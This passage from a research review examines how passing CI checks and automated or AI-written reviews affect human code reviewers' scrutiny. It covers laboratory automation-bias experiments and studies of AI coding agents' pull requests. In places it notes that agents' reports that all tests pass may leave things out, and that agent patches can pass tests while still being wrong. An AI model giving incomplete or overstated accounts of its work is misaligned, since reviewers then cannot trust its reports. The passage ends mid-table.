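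Reviewers may be more tempted to make this assumption with a bot than with tests. They can open the test file and see which refunds are tested, but a bot may comment on anything, so they can take the lack of a comment on the refund rule as approval.

One person in 22 expressed this fear, and the company's records neither confirm it nor rule it out. The table shows the three projects with enough data.

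| Project | Human comments per pull request, before and after the bot | Average time to close, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 → 0.29 | 2 h 48 min → 4 h 38 min |
| 2 | 0.37 → 0.08 | 6 h 6 min → 3 h 7 min |
| 3 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 20 h 22 min → 30 h 51 min |
| All three | 0.31 → 0.28 | 5 h 52 min → 8 h 20 min |

In Project 2, human comments fell by 78% and pull requests closed in half the time, which is consistent with what the developer feared. The same pattern would appear if the bot, which left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request across the projects, had raised the points that people used to raise. In Project 1, human comments doubled. The overall fall in comments was not statistically significant, and the study had no control group.

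Developers' views of the bot's effect on speed don't match the overall record either. Ten of the 22 thought it had sped up development and three thought it had slowed it, but the average time to close a pull request rose by 42%. These findings could both be true, since development involves more than closing pull requests and the ten may have worked mostly on Project 2.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads by developers from 2025 and 2026, of which 2,669 yielded usable material. A language model labelled the passages, and the researchers then used the labels to build a theory, largely by hand, with 26 concepts and 67 relationships between them.

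The theory centres on review depth, the attention a reviewer gives to a change. Heavy review loads and polished-looking code lower it, while scepticism about AI-written code raises it. Polish and a passing check could affect reviewers in a similar way, because each can serve as an easy sign of quality in place of a harder judgement. The researchers mark three relationships as contested, including the effects of automated review on code quality and on security. Some writers credit automated review with catching real defects, while others say it misses the important ones and creates false confidence.

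According to the theory, reviewers who concentrate on intent and architecture can also lose their understanding of the code itself, even if they review attentively and don't over-trust the checks. One writer compared this to tasting a dish instead of reviewing the recipe. The respondent who checks code quality more than logic might lose this understanding even if the tests caught every bug.

The collection can't show how common these experiences are. The researchers had one automated coder look for ways AI erodes review and another look for ways AI strengthens it, so both views would appear in the results however many developers held each. They treat the documents as arguments about review rather than verified accounts of practice, and warn that some come from vendors promoting a product and some may be partly machine-written.

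### How well reviewers know their own habits

Most of these accounts describe other people trusting automation too much. Pinto's respondent wrote about "a reviewer", the Beko developer wrote about "reviewers", and the coverage-bot user who suspected overdependence was talking about people in general. A writer in the collection by Agarwal and colleagues complained that "seniors are rubber-stamping code". When developers describe themselves, they say they wait for a green build or think harder about architecture, and one writer reports reading every line of AI code "like it's a puzzle". The main exception is the Gerrit reviewer who admitted that his team may trust a test's author too much. The pattern may partly reflect which quotes researchers chose to print.

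Some developers may be unwilling to admit to careless reviewing, but many may not know they do it. A reviewer who approves a faulty change because the tests passed doesn't realize they missed anything. In the earlier model, where the tests catch 60% of defective changes, a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each passing change instead of the recommended 30 approves about 4 defective ones per 100 instead of 2. At ten reviews a week, that is roughly one extra bug a month. Users may find it much later and report it to the author or a support team, so the reviewer could halve their reading time and see no reason to think anything had changed.

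Self-reports are more useful for things developers can know, such as whether they wait for CI or what they think a pass covers. Researchers can also test the beliefs that developers report. If a reviewer says that passing tests reduce the need to check the logic, researchers can use mutation testing to see whether that project's tests justify the belief.

It would also be better to ask about a particular review than about reviewing in general. Researchers could ask reviewers which of last week's passing changes they had opened the test file for, then compare the answers with a log of the files they opened. The log could also suggest whether the developers who told Newman and colleagues that their reviewing had shifted toward design still read the code line by line or had given that up to make time for design.

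## Controlled experiments on over-trust and on code review

In an experiment, researchers can plant a problem, so they know when someone has missed it. Psychologists have long done this with people who monitor automated systems, often in simulated cockpits. More recently, software researchers have planted bugs in code and shown some reviewers a comment about the code before they start reading it.

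### Students with a monitoring aid

In *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka compared undergraduates who did a simplified flying task with and without a computerised monitoring aid. The 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. If a student missed a gauge, it returned to normal after 10 seconds.

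Every student faced the same 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half the students had an aid that announced events on the screen and recommended a response. It missed six events and gave the wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Events | Number | Students with the aid responded correctly | Students without it responded correctly |
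|---|---|---|---|
| Aid announced the event correctly | 88 | 94% | 82% |
| Aid missed the event (any response counted) | 6 | 59% | 97% |
| Aid gave the wrong instruction | 6 | 35% | No instruction to follow |
| All events | 100 | 89% | 84% |

Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, while students without it overlooked only 3% of the same events. Ordinary inattention can't explain the gap in these omission errors because both groups faced identical events. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following 65% of its wrong instructions even though the gauges or the map contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

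Even so, the aid helped overall. With it, each student gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it announced correctly, about two fewer on the events it missed and about four fewer on those it got wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, which appears to be the published account of the experiment, write that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. The NASA report's figures show this for the events where the aid failed, but not for all the events together.

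On average, the students with the aid thought it detected 81% of events, when it actually detected 94%. They overlooked events even though they underestimated the aid, which suggests that the aid changed where they looked more than what they believed.

The aid doesn't seem to have helped them do other things better either. Their joystick tracking was no more accurate than the other students', and they found the task just as difficult. If code reviewers behave the same way, the attention that checks free up won't automatically go to design or to the tests.

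### Steady reliability and competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied the conditions under which people stop noticing that automation has failed. Over four 30-minute sessions, 40 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

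After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability was constant.

The researchers called the first result complacency. But it comes from comparing steady automation with varying automation, so it doesn't show that people watch good automation less closely than bad automation. The sampling model described earlier suggests that some of what looks like complacency may be a sensible division of attention.

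A project's test suite is closer to the steady condition, since it probably catches about the same share of bugs from month to month. A reviewer's day is often closer to the condition with several tasks. Developers usually review between stretches of their own programming, and whoever submitted the change may be pressing them to finish.

In their 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found that both affect experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't remove complacency. This suggests that a senior developer could make the same mistake as a junior one, though none of the review's main evidence concerns reading code.

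Experienced people may also be wrong about what they checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of glass cockpits, which have computer screens in place of most dials. The pilots flew scenarios in which relying on the automation could lead to omission and commission errors. When they described their decisions, they were likely to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. A code reviewer who says they looked at the tests for partial refunds could be making the same honest mistake.

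### How a tick leads to omission errors

Developers in the survey by Bernardo and colleagues mentioned the automation of manual work more often than any other influence of CI on review. Before the online shop adopted CI, a reviewer might have started the program and tried a few refunds by hand. Now the reviewer tries none, and the tests cover only full refunds, so partial refunds go untested until a customer requests one.

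This can happen even when the reviewer doesn't overestimate the tests. Alberdi et al. (2009) review omission errors made with alerting systems, which warn a person when they detect a problem. They describe several mechanisms behind these errors and argue that terms like "over-reliance" can misrepresent the causes. Their argument matters for code review because a reviewer who knows that tests are incomplete can still forget to ask what this particular set leaves out.

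A passing check also gives the reviewer no error message to start from. Skitka's students were in a similar position when a gauge on their screen went into the red and no message alerted them to it.

When passing checks have usually been right, reviewers find it easier to stop looking for defects. In the earlier example, 80 of the 88 passing changes are sound, and reviewers may never hear about the defective ones they miss, so nearly every passing check they relied on seems to them to have been right.

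### Reviewing after another reviewer

Some experiments have tested how seeing another opinion changes what code reviewers find. In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 developers each reviewed one of two Java changes online. Each change had three planted bugs, two of them of the same type. Half of the developers saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of those two bugs, and the others saw no comments.

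The researchers expected the comment to help people find the other bug in the pair and distract them from the third. In the first change, the comment was about a null value, a missing value that crashes the program when used. Developers rarely check function inputs for null values because they expect whoever calls the function to have done so. In the second change, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the program returns the wrong answer.

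| Subject of the comment | Bug still to find | Found by reviewers who saw the comment | Found by reviewers who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null value | Second null value | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Null value | Wrong answer | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner case | Second corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner case | Null value | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

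Only the first difference was statistically significant. A comment about a kind of bug that reviewers don't usually look for reminded them to look for it, and the researchers found no evidence that comments made reviewers overlook other bugs. They conclude that comments are helpful reminders and that projects have no reason to hide them from later reviewers.

The evidence that comments do no harm is weaker than the evidence that they help. In the first change, reviewers who saw the comment found the unrelated bug 15 percentage points less often. With 38 people, the data are compatible with their odds of finding it being anywhere from a tenth to twice those of reviewers who didn't see the comment. The researchers argue that a larger sample would probably show only a trivial effect, but a true drop of 15 points would matter to most teams.

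These comments described a real bug and made reviewers think of others like it. A failed check with a clear error message might help in the same way, but a passing check doesn't bring any kind of bug to mind.

After each review, the researchers revealed the planted bugs and asked the developers why they had missed them. One of the main reasons developers gave for missing the wrong-answer bug in the first change was that they had assumed the tests covered all the corner cases. For the second change, some said that they had not thought of the corner case because of the tests.

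These developers could see the test code on the same page, below the change, and could have checked whether it covered that case. This is an omission error in code review, or close to one, since the tests discouraged people from looking for a bug that the tests didn't catch. But the paper doesn't report how many people gave this reason. The developers had also just learned that they had missed a bug, and blaming the tests is an easy excuse.

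The experiment may underestimate how much people rely on tests. The researchers asked participants to find as many defects as possible in as little time as possible, and to ignore design and maintainability. Of the 243 people who opened the experiment, they kept only the 85 who hadn't skipped or skimmed the change. That is reasonable for a study of comments, but it would exclude a reviewer who sees that tests exist and approves within a minute.

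### Reviewing after an AI system

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied how starting from a complete automated review affects reviewers. They recruited 29 participants, all but one of them professional developers, and analysed 72 reviews of small Java or Python programs. They had planted one to seven issues in each program. Most of these made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it behave incorrectly.

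Each participant reviewed a different program under each of up to three conditions. In the first, they reviewed the program from scratch. In the second, they received a review by GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT Plus, and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third, they received a review that correctly named every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and presented it as automatically generated, to simulate a future tool that finds every issue.

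| Average per review, unless stated | From scratch | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the review provided | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues the reviewer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted issues found (typical share) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
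| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments reported more issues than reviewers who worked alone, but the extra issues were mostly minor, and these reviewers found no more of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found on their own averaged 1.8, and the other issues from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only modestly, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact averages. In one program, GPT-4 missed a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16. Like the error in the shop's subtraction, this is a small mistake in a line that looks normal.

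Reviewers who saw an automated review took 14 or 15 minutes longer on average, but none of the differences in time or confidence was statistically significant. The researchers discarded 13 of the 72 time measurements because of obvious errors, which might happen, for example, when a reviewer takes a break.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that the automated review biased reviewers' attention, since reviewers mostly commented on the lines it pointed to. The GPT-4 reviews included 42% of the planted issues on average, and people reviewing without help found half. If reviewers given the GPT-4 reviews had kept that 42% and found half of the rest, they would have reported about 71%. They typically reported 50%, so they seem to have found few of the issues that GPT-4 missed.

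But that calculation assumes the issues GPT-4 missed were as easy to find as the others. If GPT-4 mostly named issues that people would have found anyway, a reviewer who read the program as closely as ever would also have finished at about 50%. The same problem arises with defects left after a passing check.

The overlap in the lines that people commented on doesn't settle this either, because all the reviewers of a given program in the GPT-4 condition began with the same comments and kept most of them. But the average reviewer in that condition commented on about as many lines as one who worked alone, despite starting with nearly nine issues, and added fewer issues of their own (4.7, compared with 7.7). Some of that difference must be issues they would have raised if GPT-4 hadn't already done so, but the two results together make it likely that people searched less widely.

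That happened even though they spent no less time. Reading, checking and editing the comments took up time that people could have used to search the rest of the program. So review time isn't a reliable measure of scrutiny when an automated tool gives the reviewer something to read.

A tick takes almost no time to read and doesn't point to any lines, so it can't steer reviewers in this way, but a coverage report can because it often marks the lines that the tests never execute. If the shop had only the two full-refund tests, the report would direct its reviewer to the faulty subtraction. If the author then added the test with the $40 refund from an $80 order, the report would mark that line as covered and the reviewer would probably look elsewhere.

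With only 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the researchers' statistical model, the GPT-4 review barely changed the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error runs from about halving those odds to doubling them. The results do rule out a simpler form of over-trust, in which people accept a review without further work. Those given a complete, correct review could have accepted it in five minutes, but they typically spent as long as anyone else and added issues of their own.

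Automated reviews have also improved since GPT-4. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI review agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each of which contained a bug that developers later confirmed. The best agent named the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. The agents did much worse on code from a large company, where finding a bug more often requires knowledge of the rest of the project.

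These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's 42%, because the bugs and the scoring differ. But today's reviewers probably start from better comments than Tufano's participants did. They would gain more from reading those comments and miss problems less often if they looked no further, but they would also have fewer chances to learn that the tool misses things.

### Human and machine labels

Researchers at the University of Michigan ran two experiments that held the code fixed and changed only the author's label. The experiments show whether reviewers respond to a cue unrelated to what the code does.

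In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), ten students reviewed six patches to a Java charting program while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers randomly labelled three patches as the work of an automated repair tool and three as the work of an invented human developer. Participants spent 348 seconds on machine-labelled patches and 350 on human-labelled ones. They accepted 60% of the machine-labelled patches and 52% of the human-labelled ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their judgements were about equally accurate for both.

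However, they divided the time differently, looking more at the patched code when the patch was labeled human-written and more at the tests when it was labeled machine-written. This pattern is consistent with reallocation, and a study that measured only time or decisions would have missed it. The researchers suggest that participants may have wanted to check that a machine's patch was correct, or may have found its code less readable.

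The evidence for this shift is weak. For the overall pattern, the paper reports F(1, 5) = 2.149 with p < 0.05, but that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.2. A separate test did find significantly more attention to the code for human-labelled patches. The participants were ten students who had never worked on this program, so the study is more useful for showing what eye tracking can detect than for showing how professionals read.

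Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, showed 60 real pull requests to 37 students inside a brain scanner. Each pull request had a picture of its supposed author, a man, a woman or a computer, and the researchers switched the pictures between two groups of participants. Students accepted 84.4% of the pull requests with a woman's picture, 79.7% with a man's and 78.0% with a computer's.

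The researchers conclude that people are less likely to accept changes by machines than the average for changes with human labels. But the machine-labelled and man-labelled pull requests are less than two points apart, which could easily be chance. Most of the difference from the human average comes from the pull requests with a woman's picture.

Participants had 25 seconds for each pull request, and the average one changed fewer than three lines. The pull requests came from popular projects, and the researchers hadn't planted any bugs, so the acceptance rates don't show whether a label made anyone miss a problem. Both experiments suggest that a label has at most a modest effect on decisions about the same code. Unlike a label, a check result contains information about whether the code works, so reviewers have good reason to respond to it.

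### From the cockpit to the pull request

The students in Skitka's monitoring experiment overlooked 41% of the events that the aid missed, even though they could look at their gauges and knew that the gauges were always right. Code reviewers can likewise read the change for themselves, but that may not ensure that they check it.

Working out what a refund function does with a $30 return takes several minutes, though, much longer than looking at a gauge. Reviewers therefore have a stronger reason to rely on the tests instead of checking the code themselves. But they also have far more time than the 10 seconds the students had, so they are less likely to miss a problem just because they were busy at the wrong moment.

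The laboratory results on commission errors apply poorly to passing CI checks. The aid in Skitka's experiment gave people wrong instructions, while a tick correctly shows that certain checks ran without a failure and is not a recommendation to merge. Reviewers would come closer to a commission error if they asked an author to change sound code because a flaky test had failed.

Omission errors carry over to code review better, but only if reviewers take the tick to mean more than that the tests passed. The aid in Skitka's experiment was supposed to announce every event, so when it missed one, its silence wrongly implied that nothing had happened. The tick on the refund function is accurate, because the two tests did pass, and it misleads only a reviewer who takes it to mean that refunds work, as at least one survey respondent seemed to do.

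Students without the aid noticed 97% of the events that the aid missed, so nearly all the omissions among students who had the aid were due to it. Code reviewers, by contrast, miss many bugs even without automation. In the experiment by Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli, between 12% and 82% of the developers who saw no comment found a given planted bug. If only 12% of reviewers notice a missing check for null values, a tick can't lower that share much. A tick could do the most harm with bugs that most careful reviewers would find, such as the faulty subtraction.

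Finally, the students had to keep a joystick moving at all times, whereas reviewers can put their other work aside. A developer who sets aside an hour for one change is much like the participants who only had to monitor, and who noticed failures very efficiently, while one who does six reviews between two meetings is more like those who also had to fly the plane.

The laboratory results therefore make it likely that busy reviewers who interpret a tick broadly will miss some bugs they would otherwise have found. The results are almost no help in estimating how many, because the size of the effect depends on how hard the bugs are, how long checking takes and what else the reviewer has to do.

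### The missing trial

An experiment could measure the effect directly by showing different reviewers the same code with different check results. Tufano and colleagues list nine earlier controlled experiments on code review. The researchers varied the review tool, the order of the files and whether earlier comments were visible, among other things, but never the check result. The list dates from 2024 and may be incomplete, so such an experiment may exist. The experiments on comments, automated reviews and author labels can't substitute for one, because the tests and their results were the same for all reviewers.

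In the simplest experiment, researchers would plant bugs in a set of code changes, randomly assign each reviewer to see a green tick, a red cross or no check result, and count the bugs each group found. Comparing the first two groups with the third would show whether a pass lowers scrutiny and whether a failure raises it. Comparing only passing and failing pull requests can't separate these two effects.

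The check results shown to reviewers should be true. A tick is accurate only if the project's tests miss the planted bugs, so the faulty subtraction would qualify but a crash on every order would not. For the red cross, the researchers could have a check fail for a reason unrelated to the change, such as a server timeout. The code would then be identical in all three groups, although reviewers who read the error message might ignore the failure.

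A harder problem is that, as the review-time model showed, a sensible reviewer spends less time on a passing change and misses a larger share of its bugs. If the trial put as many bugs in changes with a tick as in changes without one, reviewers who did this would look careless. The researchers could avoid this by telling all participants at the start that every change had passed the tests, then showing the tick to only half the participants. The tick would then add no information, and any drop in the number of bugs found would be an effect of seeing it. The red cross would need a separate trial, because it would contradict what the researchers had told participants.

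Participants should also have other demands on their attention. Parasuraman and colleagues found no effect of steady reliability when monitoring was the only task, so a trial in which people only look for bugs might find nothing even if ticks do harm in a busy office. A deadline with a queue of reviews, or a programming task of their own, would be more realistic. Most of the changes should be sound, both for realism and because participants would soon stop trusting the ticks if every change contained a bug.

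The researchers should record which bugs each person finds, whether they open the test file, how long they spend on each part of the code and whether they approve the change. They should also plant different kinds of bugs, including some in the tests, such as an assertion that expects the wrong refund. If people who saw a passing tick found fewer logic bugs but more design problems than people who didn't, that would be evidence that the tick shifted their attention from logic to design.

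The trial would have to be large. Suppose reviewers find half of the planted bugs without a tick, as they did in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, and 40% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 385 reviews of defective changes in each group, or 1,155 for three groups. If only one change in five is defective, participants would have to do 5,775 reviews, which would take more than 1,900 hours at 20 minutes each. If the tick lowered the share found from 50% to 25%, about 275 hours would be enough. The existing experiments had around 20 reviews per group, so they could detect only differences of roughly 25 percentage points or more.

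A company could run the trial on its real work, so that nobody would have to review anything extra and reviewers would have their usual distractions. Its review tool could hide passing checks from a random half of reviewers until they had submitted their decisions, while still blocking any change that failed. The company would then count the bugs it later traced to each group's approvals. If reviewers who saw the passing checks approved 4 defective changes per 100 and the others approved 2, about 1,140 changes per group would be enough to detect the difference. In practice it would take more, because some bugs go unnoticed for years and others are never found.

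## How people review agent-written changes that arrive with test results

Suppose the online shop gives the refund function to an AI coding agent. The agent writes the function and its tests, runs them, edits the code until they pass, and opens a pull request, stating in the description that all tests pass. The project's CI then runs and adds a green tick. The reviewer now sees two favourable results for code that perhaps no person has read.

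### The agent's report and the project's own result

The agent's report covers whatever the agent ran on its own machine. It can include checks that CI doesn't run, such as starting a shop's website and trying a refund. But a reviewer can't confirm the report without a log or a command to rerun, and the agent may have left something out.

CI runs on machines the project controls and usually runs the project's existing tests along with the agent's new ones, so it can catch damage to other parts of the program. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), a research roadmap, notes that many agent patches that passed unit tests, which check small pieces of code, failed broader CI checks because of style problems or hidden regressions (features that used to work and no longer do).

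CI adds much less information about whether the new tests are correct. If the agent has misunderstood the refund rule, its tests will contain the same mistake and pass both on the agent's machine and in CI. When an agent edits until its tests pass, the remaining faults are mostly ones those tests can't detect, as with the human author in the earlier example.

A reviewer might count the agent's passing tests and the CI pass as separate confirmations. In the earlier calculation, one pass from tests that catch 60% of defective changes lowered the chance of a defect from 20% to 9%. A pass from a second, independent set of equally strong tests would lower it to about 4%. But if CI only reruns the tests the agent already ran, the chance stays at about 9%. Under the earlier review-time model, a reviewer who believed the chance was 4% would spend 13 minutes on the change instead of 30.

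### Passing changes that are still wrong

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two studies of how often agent-written code passes its tests but is still wrong. Both used SWE-bench, which gives an agent a real problem reported on GitHub and then runs the project's tests on its solution. Aleithan and colleagues examined 251 patches from a GPT-4-based agent by hand and found that 12.75% were incorrect but passed the tests. Another team examined three systems and found that, on average, 7.8% of the patches that passed were incorrect. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the first is a share of all the patches and the second is a share of those that passed.

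Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes than these systems did. But the benchmark uses tests that the project's own developers wrote and the agent hasn't seen. Tests that an agent wrote for itself would probably miss more faults. Maintainers would also probably reject a larger share of patches than these studies counted as incorrect, because a correct patch can still be unsuitable, for example if it duplicates existing code.

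*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' attempts to speed up slow code. Of 30 fixes that people had merged, 18 delivered the improvement by the researchers' standard, and nine gave no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code. Such a test can show that the fix broke nothing, but not that it made the code faster. The researchers found no association between including a test and getting the fix merged, though with samples this small they could have missed one.

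### The AIDev dataset

Much of the evidence on how people handle agents' work in real projects comes from AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 GitHub repositories. Most studies use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars. AIDev also includes the comments, reviews and commits for this subset.

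Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests (65%), so an average over the whole set mostly describes Codex and its users. Farrag (2026) points out in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that many agents open pull requests under the account of the developer who uses them. The recorded submitter is then often the person who asked for the change, and may be the only person who read it.

As a comparison group, AIDev includes 6,618 pull requests labelled as human-written. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) checked these for *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* and removed 1,044 (16%) that bots or AI agents had created. Studies that use all 6,618 will therefore understate any difference between human and agent work.

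### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Duma's team found that 61% of the 33,596 pull requests by agents had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had at least one from a person. The share without a review was 29% in repositories for which the dataset also has human-written pull requests, and 74% in the rest. The researchers couldn't detect reviewers who read a change and said nothing.

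The table compares the two kinds of pull request within repositories that had both. Steering comments tell an AI agent to do something, such as fix a style error. Direct review comments are all other comments by people, except those that deal with CI and similar tools. The last two rows are calculated from the study's counts.

| | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Had any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
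| Had a review from a person | 30% | 31% |
| Share of people's comments that steered an agent | 26% | 2% |
| Direct review comments by people, per pull request | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Direct and steering comments by people, per pull request | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Duma and colleagues stress that people took part about equally often whether or not an agent had written the code. But people wrote about 40% fewer direct review comments per pull request on agent-written code, which looks like less scrutiny.

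Part of that gap comes from how the researchers sorted the comments. They counted a comment as steering if it named an agent and contained a command such as "fix" or "update". If a reviewer works through the refund function, finds the bug and asks Copilot to fix the subtraction, the comment counts as steering even though it came from careful review. With steering comments included, the gap shrinks to about 20%. Reviewers may also write less to an agent because they don't need to teach it anything or be tactful. The study didn't control for the size of the changes, so agents' pull requests may have contained less to discuss.

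Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when the code was AI-generated (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*). But Khelifi and colleagues found that people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's (cited in Farrag). Both results could be true if a smaller share of agent pull requests gets a person's attention but those that do need more correction.

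Farrag's study measured how often review comments drew on knowledge of the rest of the project, which tests can't replace. In 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent could have reused. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many such references. The study found no robust difference between agents' and people's pull requests in how this share grew with project size.

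None of these comparisons separated pull requests by whether their checks had passed, so they can't show whether passing checks make people comment less on agents' code.

### Why people merge or reject agents' changes

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started with 11,048 closed agent pull requests from AIDev, all from repositories with at least 500 stars. They removed those that only bots had reviewed and inspected 717 of the remaining 9,799 by hand.

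Researchers inspected 353 rejected pull requests and found that 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing checks or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons like duplication or inactivity. For the remaining 33.1%, the researchers found neither comments nor CI failures to explain the decision. Maintainers therefore turn down agents' changes even without a visible failed check, although some of these projects may not run CI.

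Among the 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or added commits. Codex accounts for much of this share, with 165 of its 167 pull requests merged without such signs, compared with 11 of 49 from Copilot. Without Codex, the share is 62%. Even that may overstate rubber-stamping, because developers may have corrected an agent's work before opening the pull request, which would leave no trace on GitHub.

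Peralta and colleagues call all 9,799 pull requests human-reviewed, but people had closed some of the inspected ones without any comment, so the label doesn't establish that anyone read the code. The researchers also counted a failing check as evidence of an agent's failure, so the study can't show how often a failing check led a person to reject an otherwise sound change.

In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) used statistical models to find what predicts a merge. They analysed the 33,596 agent pull requests and all 6,618 labelled as human, including the 16% of the latter that Duma's team later found to be automated or would have removed. Facts about the submitter accounted for 76% of the explanatory power of the model for agent pull requests and 69% for human ones.

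The strongest predictor of a merge was whether the same person submitted and merged the pull request. The same person did both for 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones. For agents' pull requests, the odds of a merge were about 5,419 times as high when the same person did both. That figure is probably inflated, because the study counted open pull requests as unmerged, and nobody has yet merged or closed those, so there is no one to match with the submitter.

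Yoshioka and colleagues fairly warn that letting one entity both write and merge a change limits independent oversight. But the submitter is often a developer using the agent, so in many of these cases a person did decide to merge, though no second person was involved. The developer who asked for the refund function has also seen the agent's work and its test results before opening the pull request, so any effect of those results on scrutiny may already have happened.

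In the same study, each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of a merge for human pull requests but 2.8% lower odds for agents' pull requests. The researchers suggest that a long discussion of an agent's change reflects how much correction the change needs. Their six groups of predictors don't include one for check results, so the study doesn't show whether passing checks affects either relationship.

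People generally accept agents' changes less often than human developers' changes. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, cite a study of Claude Code in 157 open-source projects, in which people accepted 83.8% of agent pull requests and 91.0% of human ones. The gap was much larger in *Merged, Not Measured*, where people merged 41% of agents' performance fixes and 80% of human ones. Once a reviewer had approved a fix, people merged about 95% of both kinds. Without an approval, they merged 12% of agents' fixes and 61% of human ones, probably because developers often merge their own work without waiting for approval.

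Siddiq and colleagues also identified 1,293 security-related agent pull requests. These were merged less often and took longer to review than other agent pull requests, which the researchers attribute to heightened scrutiny. Reviewers would have reason to check security changes more closely, whatever the tests show, but review time includes waiting, and a lower merge rate may mean that the changes were worse.

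### Whether the tests fit the change

In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to measure whether pull requests come with evidence that fits what they change. They used the V-Model, which pairs each stage of design with a kind of test. For example, a change to one function's logic calls for a unit test, and a change to how two systems communicate calls for an integration test.

The researchers matched 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repositories that were close in time and, where possible, in size. A language model judged three of the four pairs by reading the pull request. For the fourth, a fixed rule used only the files to determine whether changed logic came with a unit test.

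Agents' changes included tests more often than people's did (32.5% compared with 23.7%). Across all 3,648 agent pull requests that the researchers scored, about 40% added or changed tests. An agent can still report a pass without adding a test, because it can run the existing ones.

Agents' changes had matching evidence more often than people's on all four pairs, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The gap was 16 to 18 percentage points when the language model judged the evidence, but only 6 points under the rule for unit tests. After the researchers adjusted for size, linked issues and whether the change included tests, the unit test gap disappeared and the language model's gap shrank to 7 to 11 points.

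Dautovi and Wu conclude that the model's judgements partly reflect how a pull request presents its work. For example, agents linked an issue in 29.7% of pull requests and people in 11.6%. A linked issue makes a change look better documented but doesn't mean it was tested more. A tidy description with a section on testing could impress a human reviewer in the same way, but the study didn't examine this.

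The researchers' accuracy test required the tool to agree with human raters at least 80% of the time on every pair, but it agreed between 4% and 60% of the time. When the researchers ran it again on the same pull requests, a quarter of its judgements changed. So the study doesn't establish that agents' changes come with better evidence than people's.

The human raters' results are more informative than the tool's. Two people independently judged the same 25 pull requests, and their agreement was 0.154 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Unfamiliar categories may partly explain the low score. But if two people who set out to judge whether the evidence fits the change agree only slightly more often than chance, a busy reviewer is unlikely to judge it well from a description and a passing check.

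### What reviewers say about agents' changes that pass

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who had code review experience. Of these, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. In one set of questions, respondents rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for further explanation, a change that had passed CI. The table shows the percentage who were likely or very likely to do so.

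| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
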